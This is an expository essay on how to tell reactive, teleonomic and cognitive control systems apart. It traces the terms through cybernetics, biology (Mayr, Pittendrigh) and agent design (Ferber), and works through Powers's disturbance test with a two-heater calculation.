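# Reactive, teleonomic and cognitive control systems: how to tell the three levels apart

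## What the three levels mean and where the terms come from

A control system is anything, living or built, whose actions depend on what it senses. Thermostats, bacteria, cats, guided torpedoes and people are all control systems. They differ in how they sense and act, and one way to sort them is into three levels: reactive, teleonomic and cognitive.

The human body supplies an example of each. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The tap determines the response. The kick isn't aimed at any particular foot position, and if something blocks it, it isn't repeated. The body also shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat, and both responses bring its core temperature back towards 37 °C, whether or not the person knows anything about body temperature. The third example is planning a drive across town. Sitting at a kitchen table, the driver considers streets that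 are out of sight and a destination still an hour away. If the radio reports a closed bridge, the driver drops that route without first having to reach the bridge.

In a reactive system, such as the knee-jerk reflex, the present stimulus determines the action, and nothing corrects the result towards an end state. A teleonomic system, such as temperature control, reaches or keeps an end state despite disturbances. It does this through its design or evolved organisation, without representing the end state. In a cognitive system, such as one that plans routes, the action depends on internal states that represent goals or situations, and the system can use those states when what they represent is absent.

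In control engineering, the controlled variable is the quantity that a system holds near some value, here the core temperature. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a cold wind, that would change this variable if the system did nothing. *Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics* (2019) lists three ways of coping with disturbances. Buffering absorbs them passively, as a layer of fat does. Feedforward responds to a disturbance before it affects the variable, as when someone sees snow through the window and puts on a coat. Feedback measures the result and uses the error to correct the next action, so shivering continues until the body has warmed up. Feedforward is quick, but it can't detect that the coat is too thin. Feedback has to wait for an error, but it copes with disturbances that nobody foresaw.

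A householder sets a thermostat's goal, which is the temperature it maintains. In simple organisms, genes fix the goal, which stays the same throughout life and across the species. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes such a goal as built into the controller, so nobody needs to choose it. The goal is usually a range rather than a point, because several slightly different outcomes will do.

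The examples above share one body, so the labels fit loops better than whole creatures. According to *Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics*, complex nervous systems combine buffering, feedforward and feedback at several levels, and higher goals set the targets of lower ones. The loops can be separated only so neatly. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control in animals and machines, warned that a richly interconnected system is not just a collection of more or less independent feedback circuits. Drack and Pouvreau (2015) quote the passage in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*.

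### The classification of 1943

The idea behind the teleonomic level owes a great deal to a 1943 essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* defined behaviour as any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside. It classified behaviour by the object's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignored the object's internal structure, so the same scheme could apply to an amoeba and a torpedo.

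The first distinction is between passive and active behaviour, and it depends on where the output energy comes from. In passive behaviour, none of it comes from the object. A thrown stone is a clear example, and a soaring bird is a less obvious one, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it throughout. In active behaviour, the object supplies the output energy, though it may have stored that energy from an earlier input.

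Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that "may be interpreted" is vague and defends the notion with examples. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs from these because reaching a target is part of how the machine itself works.

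The third split, which matters most here, divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. Feedback here means negative feedback: the remaining error with respect to the goal controls the action and restrains any output that would overshoot. A frog's strike at a fly has no such feedback, because the movement is so fast that a signal from the eye could hardly reach the muscles in time to change it. The essay is slightly inconsistent on this point, since it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback and then includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. Timing seems to resolve the inconsistency, because the frog needs a signal from the fly to launch the strike, but no further signal modifies the strike once it has begun.

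Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for the feedback branch. Teleology, explanation by ends, had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. Feedback avoids this problem because the error comes before the correction, as when a torpedo's current deviation from its course turns the rudder.

Feedback also has its own kind of failure. A machine chasing a moving lamp may overshoot badly, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot again in the other direction, and swing wider until it misses altogether. The essay compares this with a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as a glass of water approaches the mouth. Growing swings help with classification because they are a sign of a feedback loop. A frog's strike can miss, but it doesn't produce these swings because the frog doesn't correct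 the strike while it is under way.

Finally, feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it responds to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving one. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks predictions by the number of paths involved: one for the cat, two for a person throwing a stone at a moving target, and more for an archer. It suggests that the nervous systems of rats and dogs probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, while humans may reach quite high orders. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information.

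Two of the three levels fit easily into this tree. The frog's strike is reactive as defined above, because the sight of the fly fixes the movement and nothing corrects it. The amoeba and a simple homing torpedo are teleonomic. The cat is harder to classify, because the predictive branch cannot simply be equated with the cognitive level. A device can extrapolate a target's path from the position and speed it is currently sensing, yet have no internal state that would be useful once the target has gone. The essay's method cannot directly detect this difference, because a representation is inside the object and the method leaves out the object's internals.

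They conceded that each split in their tree arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and groups together everything that lacks it, and that the criteria for the splits have little to do with each other. They could equally have divided behaviour into linear and non-linear. They kept this version because it isolates prediction, makes purpose a respectable concept again and treats machines and organisms alike.

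Wiener later named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics". The temperature example came from physiology. Drack and Pouvreau recount that early work on feedback drew on Walter Cannon's idea of homeostasis, the way an organism keeps its temperature, blood glucose and acid-base balance steady.

### Pittendrigh, Mayr and the word "teleonomic"

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that biologists had for a time been willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. The second sentence sounded like teleology, which Pittendrigh took to mean that the end itself brings the process about, either by acting backwards in time or through an agent who has the end in mind. He thought this caution was misplaced, because one can describe an animal as directed towards an end without saying what causes its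 behaviour. He therefore proposed that biologists call end-directed systems "teleonomic", since recognising an end "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011, *Teleonomy*).

Hennig corrects Pittendrigh on two points. Aristotle distinguished final causes from efficient ones and did not hold the view that Pittendrigh attributed to him. Pittendrigh also claimed to have invented the word, but the psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" in 1937 for a way of describing people by what they seem to be trying to do, rather than by inner traits that supposedly cause their conduct.

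Pittendrigh and Allport, then, both use "teleonomic" for a kind of description that doesn't specify a mechanism, so the word can also apply to systems that represent their ends. In Pittendrigh's sense, the driver at the kitchen table is teleonomic too, because she is as end-directed as the turtle. The three-level scheme uses the word more narrowly, for systems that reach their end state without representing it.

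The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr began the narrowing in the 1970s, when he sorted processes by why they reach an end. A teleomatic process reaches its end through physical law alone. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (2006), Allen MacNeill's summary of Mayr's 1974 paper, gives the examples of a red-hot iron bar cooling to room temperature and a rock falling to the ground. A teleonomic process reaches its end because a program directs it, as when a fertilised egg develops into an adult or beavers build a dam. Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end.

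In a 1992 essay, Mayr distinguished purposive from teleonomic behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the organism mentally represents a goal and acts in order to attain it. Mayr believed that many mammals and birds behave purposively. He still considered it teleonomic when a bacterium moves towards oxygen, a salmon returns to its natal stream or a body regulates its temperature. He regarded both kinds as goal-directed.

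This is the closest the biological literature comes to the border between the teleonomic and cognitive levels, and the three-level scheme adopts that border. The lower end of the scheme fits Mayr's categories less well. His teleomatic processes are not a lowest level of control, because a falling rock senses nothing and is not a control system. He also has no separate category for mere reaction. According to Okasha, the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee jerk is as programmed as the salmon's journey, though hardly anyone would call the knee jerk goal-directed. The main dispute about the lower border is whether a program, a feedback loop or something else makes a system teleonomic.

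Hennig also objects, fairly, that Mayr built an explanation into a word that Pittendrigh had meant only to describe. If "teleonomic" means "directed by a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process lacks a program. The working definition above carries a milder form of the same risk, because it also requires that no representation of the end state is at work inside the system. Anyone who calls a system teleonomic has to be ready to withdraw the label if such a representation turns up.

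### Ferber's two axes

The terms "reactive" and "cognitive" are paired in a different literature, on the design of artificial agents. Ferber (1995), in *Les Systèmes Multi Agents*, a French textbook on programs and robots that work in groups, starts by distinguishing two schools. The cognitive school builds a few capable agents, each with a store of knowledge, explicit goals and plans. The reactive school builds many simple agents and cites the example of ant colonies, which find food, tend their larvae and build their nests without any ant directing the others.

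Ferber found this opposition too simple and split it into two questions. The first is how an agent relates to the world. He called an agent cognitive if it has an explicit, symbolic representation of the world from which it can reason, and reactive if whatever it "knows" is built into the link between its sensors and its movements. The second is what directs the agent's conduct. Conduct is *téléonomique* if explicit goals inside the agent direct it, and reflex if perceptions govern it, so that the source of the action lies in the surroundings. The two questions are independent, so combining their answers gives four types of agent.

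| | Cognitive (explicit model of the world) | Reactive (no such model) |
|---|---|---|
| Teleonomic conduct (goals inside the agent) | Intentional agent: makes plans to reach its goals | Drive-led agent: for example, keeps up its energy level |
| Reflex conduct (perceptions govern action) | "Module" agent: for example, a database that answers requests | Tropic agent: responds only to the local state of its surroundings |

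On this grid, "reactive" and "cognitive" are opposite ends of one axis, and "teleonomic" is one end of the other. An agent can therefore be both reactive and teleonomic, as the drive-led type is. The three-level order is one path through the grid, from the tropic agent at the bottom right up to the drive-led agent and then across to the intentional one.

The three levels leave out a fourth combination, a system that has representations but no goal. A database may hold a detailed description of distant things, as a cognitive system does, but it maintains no end state and only answers requests, as a reactive system does. Ranking the levels in a single order forces us to call it one or the other, and either label hides part of how it works. This would not have worried Ferber much, since he placed modules of this kind at the very limit of what counts as an agent and noted that most cognitive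 agents are intentional. The omission matters more where people build systems that hold a great deal of information and have no goal of their own. At the least, the fourth combination means that the levels are not cumulative, because a system can use representations without holding anything steady.

The single order also doesn't distinguish between representing a goal and representing a situation. A drive-led robot can have an explicit target for its battery charge but no map of the room, and a module can have a map without a target. The definition of the cognitive level covers both cases because it mentions "goals or situations", but anyone classifying a particular system should say which one the system represents.

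Ferber considered anticipation perhaps the essential difference between cognitive and reactive agents, and he illustrated it with a robot at a locked door. The cognitive robot plans in advance to go to the key, take it, go to the door and unlock it. The reactive robot follows four rules. If it is at the door with a key, it opens the door. If it is at the door without a key, it tries the door anyway. If the door does not open and it has no key, it looks for one. If it sees a key while searching, it takes it and returns to the door. Both robots get through. When the door is locked, the cognitive robot makes fewer trips, because the reactive robot has to walk to the door before it can respond to the lock. But when the door happens to be unlocked, the reactive robot opens it at once, while the cognitive robot fetches a key it doesn't need. Ferber remarked that the simplicity of the four rules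 is evidence of the designer's intelligence more than the robot's.

By the definitions used here, this "reactive" robot is teleonomic. It ends up with the door open whether or not someone has locked it, and it takes corrective action when an attempt fails. Its rules specify the end state only as the situation in which they call for no further action. Ferber's *téléonomique* requires explicit goals, which is nearly the opposite of the working definition here.

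He called the line between tropic and drive-led agents fairly arbitrary, because inner drives and outer stimuli usually trigger behaviour together, and for most of the book he called both kinds reactive agents. He also drew the cognitive axis as a continuum. Agents near the reactive end adapt by storing a few numbers, agents further along have a map-like picture of their surroundings, and the agent at the far end plans everything from a symbolic model that it keeps up to date.

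### How far usage varies

Some terms have incompatible meanings across these literatures, and "reactive" is the worst case. In *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, De Florio (2014) goes through the 1943 classification and calls systems "reactive" if feedback drives their behaviour and "proactive" if they extrapolate. His reactive systems are therefore the teleonomic systems of the three-level scheme, and his term does not cover the frog's strike.

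The meaning of "teleonomic" has varied just as much. Hennig notes that the evolutionary biologist George Williams used "teleonomy" to mean a branch of science, the study of adaptation. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod reserved the word for living things whose objective is to conserve and multiply their species, which would exclude thermostats. *Grounds for Cognition* (1994), by the philosopher Radu Bogdan, has a chapter on "teleonomic guidance" that discusses bacteria.

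The phrase "goal-directed" has two senses, which Okasha distinguishes. In the older debate about purpose in biology, an insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed. Researchers in animal cognition use the same insect as an example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because they require a mental representation of the goal. Authors who use different senses can therefore appear to contradict each other even when they agree on all the facts about the insect.

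The work most similar to the three-level scheme may be that of the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, he distinguishes functions that behaviour serves without the agent representing them in its mind from true goals that drive action. He also describes a "reactive but anticipatory" device, which works with expectations. In slides from a conference talk, Castelfranchi (2011) called stimulus-response agents "goal-oriented" but not "goal-directed", because they have no internal representation of the goal. His distinctions resemble those between the three levels but do not match them exactly, because his first class includes anything that behaves usefully, whether or not a feedback loop is involved.

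Searches in English and French turned up no text that uses "reactive", "teleonomic" and "cognitive" as successive levels of a single scale. The scheme combines the feedback criterion from a 1943 paper, Pittendrigh's word "teleonomic", Mayr's upper boundary, and the terms "reactive" and "cognitive" from the literature on agents. None of these sources proposed the whole scheme. This report uses the three terms in the senses illustrated by the knee, body temperature and the planned route, even where an author prefers a different label. A teleonomic system needs no genetic program and need not be alive. A system that only follows physical law, like the cooling iron bar, is on none of the levels. If a system represents its surroundings but pursues no end, its classification includes both facts, because a single level would hide one of them.

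## How to tell a teleonomic system from a reactive one

### Choosing what to classify

One body can contain all three levels, so each loop has to be classified separately, rather than the whole organism. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, a neuroscientist's case for studying goals, Yin (2013) gives the example that while he writes at his desk, his body controls his head position, temperature, blood sugar and direction of gaze, and no single control system could handle them all. A loop here means the path from a sensor through an action to whatever the action changes. It is closed if that change gets back to the sensor, and open if it doesn't.

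A closed loop also changes many things it does not control. Cruise control holds a car's speed steady by varying the fuel supply, which also alters the engine's noise and temperature. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter on feedback in human behaviour, calls these uncontrolled side effects. On a hilly road, fuel use varies widely because cruise control adjusts it to keep the speed steady. Someone who tested only whether fuel use was controlled would find that it was not, and would miss the control of speed.

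Whether a system is reactive or teleonomic also depends on the time scale. A cuttlefish's strike, like the frog's, misses if an experimenter pulls the prey away just after the tentacles start to move. Yin objects to drawing conclusions from such experiments, because any control system fails when a disturbance is too fast or too strong for it. A pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same mass, but that doesn't show that pigeons cannot control their flight. The objection is fair, but if no correction can happen in the time the strike lasts, the strike is still reactive on that time scale. A second attempt after a miss would belong to a slower loop, which could be teleonomic.

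Over longer periods the target may change. Someone with a fever can shiver at 38 °C because the body has raised its target temperature and now regulates to the higher value. An observer who looked only at the overall variation in temperature across the week might mistake this change for poor control.

### The disturbance test

You can rarely tell what a system controls just by watching it. In the online demonstration *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, one mouse moves three characters at once while the user steers one of them around a stream of doughnuts. An onlooker can't tell from the movements which character the user is steering.

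The physicist and engineer William Powers developed perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to internal target values. His test for finding those perceptions has nine steps in Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, and they reduce to four:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable, in different directions and by different amounts.
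3. Compare the change with what would happen if nothing controlled the variable. If the two match, stop, because there is no sign of control. If the actual change is much smaller, find out what is opposing the disturbance.
4. Find the sensor and block it. If the opposition disappears, this was the right sensor. If the opposition continues, look for another one. If there is no sensor, the test has not shown control.

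Powers illustrates the procedure with a statue that refuses to tilt when someone pushes it. An iron rod may be propping it up from behind, in which case nothing is controlling the statue and the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod. If the base instead tilts against every push by just the right amount, that looks more like control. Wires lead from the base to a black box. Covering a photocell near the statue, which is a likely sensor, only turns on the floodlights. The real sensors are four strain gauges in the base, and the statue tilts once the experimenter disconnects them. The box was controlling the load on the base, which is related to the statue's angle but not identical to it.

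Powers also tried the method on people. A volunteer moved a handle to hold one of three drifting cursors still, while the computer added a slowly changing disturbance that the volunteer could not see. Because the cursor hardly moved, its position typically had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the handle's, even though the cursor was the one thing the volunteer could see and correct. The handle's correlation with the disturbance was about 0.995 in magnitude, because the hand had to cancel whatever the computer added.

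The experiment shows that the method finds the right variable in a case where the answer is known, and that an ordinary search for correlations would pick the wrong one. The volunteer had agreed to hold a cursor still, so everyone knew in advance that some cursor was under control. A tracking task like this falls far short of supporting Powers's belief that the result would overturn most of psychology.

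A tester can also disturb the link between an action and its result. Yin and his colleagues trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food, then raised the average number of presses per pellet from 5 to 20. The rats pressed faster and kept earning pellets at a roughly constant rate. Yin concludes that they were controlling the rate of reward. This is good evidence of compensation, though it comes from few animals. As Yin describes it, the experiment did not include the final step of blocking the sensor.

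### Two heaters

A calculation shows why the test needs all its steps. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, an unheated room would also be at 10, and the target is 20. Heater A has an outdoor thermometer and warms the room by 20 minus the outdoor reading. Here that is 20 − 10 = 10 degrees, so the room settles at exactly 20.

Heater B has its thermometer in the room. It adds 9 times the gap between 20 and the room temperature. If T is the temperature at which the room settles, then

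T = 10 + 9 × (20 − T)

which gives 10T = 190, so T = 19. B never quite reaches the target, because it needs a gap of one degree to produce its 9 degrees of heating. So far A looks like the better heater.

Now somebody opens a window, which takes away 4 degrees. Nothing has changed at A's outdoor thermometer, so A still adds 10 degrees and its room falls to 16. For B the equation becomes

T = 10 − 4 + 9 × (20 − T)

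so 10T = 186 and T = 18.6. B's room has lost only 0.4 degrees. The window cools the room, the cooler room widens the gap, and the wider gap raises the heating from 9 degrees to 12.6.

The same reasoning works for any disturbance d and any multiplier G, which engineers call the gain. Collecting the terms in T gives (1 + G) × T = 10 − d + 20G, so the disturbance shifts the room temperature by d/(1 + G). Here that is 4/(1 + 9) = 0.4 degrees. With no feedback, G is zero and the temperature shifts by the full 4 degrees. A gain of 1 would halve that shift, so a system can resist a disturbance more or less strongly. A very high gain is risky if the heater responds late, because late corrections can produce the growing swings that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in their machine that follows a lamp.

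A tester who varied only the weather would reach the wrong conclusion. If the outdoor temperature drops to 5, A adds 15 degrees and its room stays at 20, while B's room slips from 19 to 18.5. A compensates perfectly for outdoor temperature, the one disturbance it measures, so the tester needs the open window to see that A is reactive.

The heaters' outputs are just as misleading. A's heating always equals 20 minus the outdoor temperature. Solving B's equation for different outdoor temperatures gives 0.9 times that quantity, although B has no outdoor thermometer. Plotted against outdoor temperature, the heating is a straight line for both heaters, so both appear to respond to the cold outside. As in the tracking result, B's output follows a disturbance that B doesn't sense.

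Blocking the sensors distinguishes A from B. If someone jams B's thermometer at 19, B goes on adding 9 degrees whatever happens, and opening the window cools the room by the full 4 degrees, to 15. Jamming A's thermometer doesn't change the effect of the window. It does make A vulnerable to the weather, so a careless tester might think A had lost control. But the test requires blocking a sensor that measures the proposed variable, here the room temperature, and A's thermometer never measured that.

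The test can also correct the guess that B controls the room's temperature. If a lamp beside B's thermometer makes it read 3 degrees too high, the room falls to 16.3 degrees while the reading settles at 19.3. Strictly speaking, B controls the reading, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two agree. In Powers's theory, organisms likewise control what they sense and not the world directly.

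The disturbance has to last, because once somebody shuts the window, A's room returns to its earlier temperature just as B's does. It also has to be within the heater's capacity. If B's heater could add no more than 10 degrees, the open window would leave its room at 16, the same as A's. A window that took away only one degree would still separate them, because A's room would drop a whole degree, to 19, and B's only a tenth of a degree, to 18.9.

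Yin uses this reasoning to argue that many reflexes are closed loops. When bright light makes the pupil narrow, less light reaches the retina, so the response reduces what set it off. The pupil is therefore teleonomic with respect to light on the retina, even though textbooks call the response a reflex. The knee jerk still counts as reactive, since the doctor's tap is over before the leg moves and the kick can't correct it. But Yin counts muscle length among the variables the body controls, so the same nerves may well form part of a closed loop under a steady load.

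His frog example is less convincing. A frog whose brain is disconnected from its spinal cord can wipe an irritant off its foreleg with a hind leg, and it still reaches the right spot after an experimenter moves the foreleg. This rules out a fixed movement for each patch of skin. But the spinal cord might register where the foreleg is and aim accordingly, as heater A registers the weather. Moving the foreleg during the wipe, or keeping the irritant in place after it, would be a better test of feedback.

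### A ball in a bowl and a heater on a timer

A ball in a bowl seems to pass the disturbance test. It settles at the bottom wherever someone releases it. A steady wind pushes it only a little way up the side, and less far in a steeper bowl. On these results alone, a steep bowl looks like a control system with high gain.

The ball fails the test of comparing its movement with what would happen without control. That prediction has to include gravity and the slope, just as the prediction for the statue had to include the iron rod, and the ball moves exactly as predicted. It also has no sensor to block. Yin points out that all the energy that brings a pendulum back comes from the push that displaced it, whereas a control system draws on a separate supply, such as food in an animal. Heater B draws on gas or electricity. The ball, like a falling rock, is therefore not a control system and belongs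 on none of the three levels.

A heater on a timer raises the opposite problem, because it can reach an end state without any feedback. Suppose it adds 10 degrees every evening. On a 10-degree evening, the room reaches the 20 degrees the owner wants. If the weather turns colder or a window opens, the heater doesn't adjust. Success on ordinary days is weak evidence of goal-directedness, since a good designer can match a fixed routine to the usual conditions. Babcock and McShea discuss an animal example in *Agency as Internal Control*. A dung beetle has to get its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles steal it. Its brain could in principle store every muscle contraction for walking in a straight line, but one knock might then send the beetle permanently off course.

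Fixed routines and feedback can be hard to tell apart in animals. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that biologists have considered several explanations of how birds build nests: a fixed routine of movements, responses to the current state of the nest, or memory and learning. Taking sticks out of a half-built nest would help to test the first explanation. If the bird carries on as though nothing had happened, it is probably following a fixed routine. If it replaces the sticks, it is responding to the state of the nest, though the experiment would not show whether it has a finished nest in mind.

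### Other accounts of what makes a system goal-directed

The disturbance test assumes that feedback makes a system teleonomic, but several authors disagree. The two heaters are invented, so the verdicts below come from applying each author's criterion to them, and the authors might not accept every verdict.

Mayr's criterion for a teleonomic system is that it has a program. In his broad sense of the word, both heaters and the timer have one, while the ball is merely teleomatic. Hill and colleagues take Mayr to require a genetic program, and on that reading neither heater qualifies. Like Hennig, they object to building an explanation into the definition, and they point out that some bird species inherit their songs while others learn them. Mayr's criterion also has a simpler problem at the border between reactive and teleonomic systems. A program may or may not include feedback, so having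 one doesn't distinguish A from B.

Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, starts from the whole organism. Living things have to keep replacing their parts, and the parts depend on one another. For example, an enzyme makes certain reactions possible, and other parts of the cell keep producing that enzyme. The activity of the whole therefore maintains the conditions it needs to exist, and in Bich's account this maintenance is its goal. An earlier version of the account considered only the production of parts. Bich now considers that too narrow and adds regulation, which is the organism's control of its internal processes and behaviour in ways that keep it alive.

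Neither heater keeps itself in existence by warming a room. In this account, artefacts have purposes only for a designer or user, so A and B fall into the same class. The ball only converges on a final state, which Bich calls directionality and not teleology. The account works well for deciding whose goal a system serves, including whether a machine's goals can be its own. It is less useful for sorting the loops inside one animal, because a reflex that corrects nothing may still help keep the animal alive, and so can serve the animal's goal just as temperature control does.

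In Babcock and McShea's field theory, a larger surrounding field directs a goal-directed entity from outside, as sunlight directs a sunflower. The signs of goal-directedness are persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding that path from different starting points). A rock falling down a well counts as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. Mayr's teleomatic processes therefore become a weak form of teleology, and the ball in the bowl would count too. Both heaters probably qualify, because their rooms settle at the same temperature from any starting point and recover after somebody shuts the window.

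Dung beetles navigate by polarised light in the sky, and when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky, they could no longer find their way from the pile. But blocking a sensor is also the last step of Powers's test, so the result supports his theory as much as it supports field theory. Field theory is weaker at explaining where the goal comes from. Air at 16 degrees makes heater B produce more heat only because the heater's target is 20. An air conditioner in the same room with a target of 12 would be cooling. The surroundings supply information about the present state, but the target comes from inside the device. Babcock and McShea accept that internal mechanisms are necessary, but they hold that only the field gives direction.

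A stricter proposal comes from Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They begin with a problem for anyone who defines a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards. If every such end state were a goal, no system could ever fail, since wherever it ended up would be where it was meant to go. The main goal of every living thing would be to die. They ask instead for three things:

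- The behaviour must start in relation to a goal.
- While it is under way, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- It must end in a way that depends on the goal. Success should free the system to move on, and failure should lead it to persist, adjust or give up in favour of something else.

Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale. When she finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, she stops searching the house, tries a shop and finally gets some at a café. Each search serves a larger goal, and its failure changes what she does next. In their account, such goals form a network that ultimately serves to maintain the agent's whole organisation of behaviour.

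The ball fails this test, and Barandiaran and Rama describe a ball on a surface as passively undergoing forces. Heater A fails because its behaviour doesn't change when the window opens. B compensates, but it has no other method and no larger goal to fall back on. If someone removed the window, B would go on heating the street indefinitely. By this standard B is not fully goal-directed, and many simple loops in the body probably aren't either. The proposal therefore works better for agents than for separating reactive from teleonomic systems. It isn't a test for the cognitive level either, because it doesn't require an explicit code for the goal.

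Hill and colleagues, by contrast, define goal-directed action as action that can go right or wrong, and do not consider feedback about the goal essential. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury usually exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. Clotting can go wrong because the marker can be present without an injury. Platelets may meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery and form a dangerous clot there.

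On this account, heater A has a fairly good claim to be teleonomic. Outdoor cold is a marker for a cold room, and A makes a mistake when a window opens and the marker no longer matches the room. B's reading is also a marker, and the lamp example shows how it can mislead. The ball has no markers and can't make a mistake. However, Hill and colleagues write about biological systems, so counting either heater as teleonomic means extending their account to machines.

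| What makes a system goal-directed | Heater A | Heater B | Ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Yes, unless it must be genetic | Yes, unless it must be genetic | No |
| Feedback | No | Yes | No |
| Self-maintaining organisation | No, only a purpose for its user | No, only a purpose for its user | No |
| Direction by an external field | Probably | Probably | Yes, minimally |
| The three-part test | No | No, though it compensates for disturbances | No |
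| Action open to mistakes, started by markers | Yes, if machines count | Yes, if machines count | No |

Only the feedback criterion puts the two heaters in different classes, and their results do differ, since one room loses 4 degrees and the other loses 0.4. This is the main reason for drawing the border between reactive and teleonomic systems at feedback. Testing for feedback also doesn't require knowing how a system evolved or whom it serves.

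This choice leads to some awkward classifications in biology. Hill and colleagues think it is unlikely that clotting stops because the body detects that the clot has worked, though nobody has ruled this out. If they are right, clotting is reactive with respect to blood loss, even though it is obviously useful. Eating is a mixed case. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would badly overeat. Instead, a full stomach is one of the signals that end the meal. Feeding is therefore a closed loop with respect to stomach fullness, but whether it nourishes the animal depends on the food having its usual nutrients.

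The definition of a teleonomic system as one that keeps to an end state "despite disturbances" is loose, because heater A also keeps its room at 20 despite changes in the weather. The disturbances must include some that the system doesn't measure separately, and the system must cope with these by sensing their effect on the variable it controls. Heater B does this. Whether B belongs below the cognitive level is still open, since Yin calls a thermostat's set temperature a representation of a future state.

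## What a cognitive system must have that a teleonomic one lacks

Heater B, the thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees, compares its thermometer's reading with a target set by a dial or a stored number. If this counts as representing a goal, the cognitive level begins at the thermostat and hardly anything is left for the teleonomic level. Philosophers and scientists have suggested five requirements that might place the boundary above the thermostat: a represented goal, a capacity for error, internal states that don't depend on the present stimulus, a model that extends into the future, and a nervous system that maintains its own patterns of activity.

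### A represented goal

Okasha distinguishes two senses of "goal-directed". The sense used in animal psychology requires a mental representation of the goal, while the broader, physiological sense does not. To be goal-directed in the psychological sense, an animal must act from something like a desire for an outcome and something like a belief about how things are. A rat finding its way out of a maze seems to need both, along with memory and inference.

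Researchers have also argued that explanations without desires fail to account for some behavior in piping plovers and scrub jays. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from their young, and adjust the display to where the predator is and how it moves. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching.

The main difficulty comes from Okasha himself, who doubts that anyone can define physiological goal-directedness by behaviour alone. A salmon may head for its natal stream after the stream has dried up, so its goal can't simply be the state in which the journey ends. If such processes have anything in common, he suggests, it may be an inner state that represents the end state. This inner state need not be conscious, and it may belong to only one part of the organism. A system could compare it with the actual state and act on the difference, as Heater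 B does. If Heater B's target counts as a representation, then having a represented goal no longer distinguishes the rat from the thermostat.

A represented goal marks a system as cognitive only if the system can use the representation in more than one way. B compares its target with one reading to control one output, and can't use the target to choose between lighting a fire and shutting a window. The rat can combine its desire for food with what it knows about any number of mazes.

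Researchers disagree about how much use is enough. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson requires that the animal grasp the causal link between its action and the reward, and that it act only while it still wants the outcome. Experiments on outcome devaluation test the second requirement. Okasha considers the first too strict, and would attribute goals when behaviour is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires.

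Okasha admits that this is vague, and his example of the *Portia* spider shows how easily an observer can mistake a rule of thumb for planning. The spider appears to scan the terrain, then takes a detour during which it loses sight of its prey. According to Okasha, experiments have shown that it chooses each direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision.

Okasha therefore doesn't expect a fully explicit behavioural test. He thinks the philosopher Daniel Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real goals from apparent ones, though there are clear cases on either side.

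### A capacity for error

Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If a mental state stood for whatever caused it, misrepresentation would be impossible, because each mistake would widen the state's meaning to include its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Because a fox caused her state, the state would mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would be right.

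Teleological theories of content use the idea of a function to explain how a mental state can be wrong. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a mental state can have the function of indicating cats and sometimes fail to indicate them. In most of these theories, a function comes from a history of natural selection or learning. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire because it has no such function.

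This rules out smoke but still includes many other things. Heater B's designer meant its reading to match the room's temperature, so a reading raised by the lamp beside the thermometer is wrong. Platelets can likewise start a clot where there is no injury. If either case counts as misrepresentation, then systems far simpler than anything most people would call cognitive can misrepresent.

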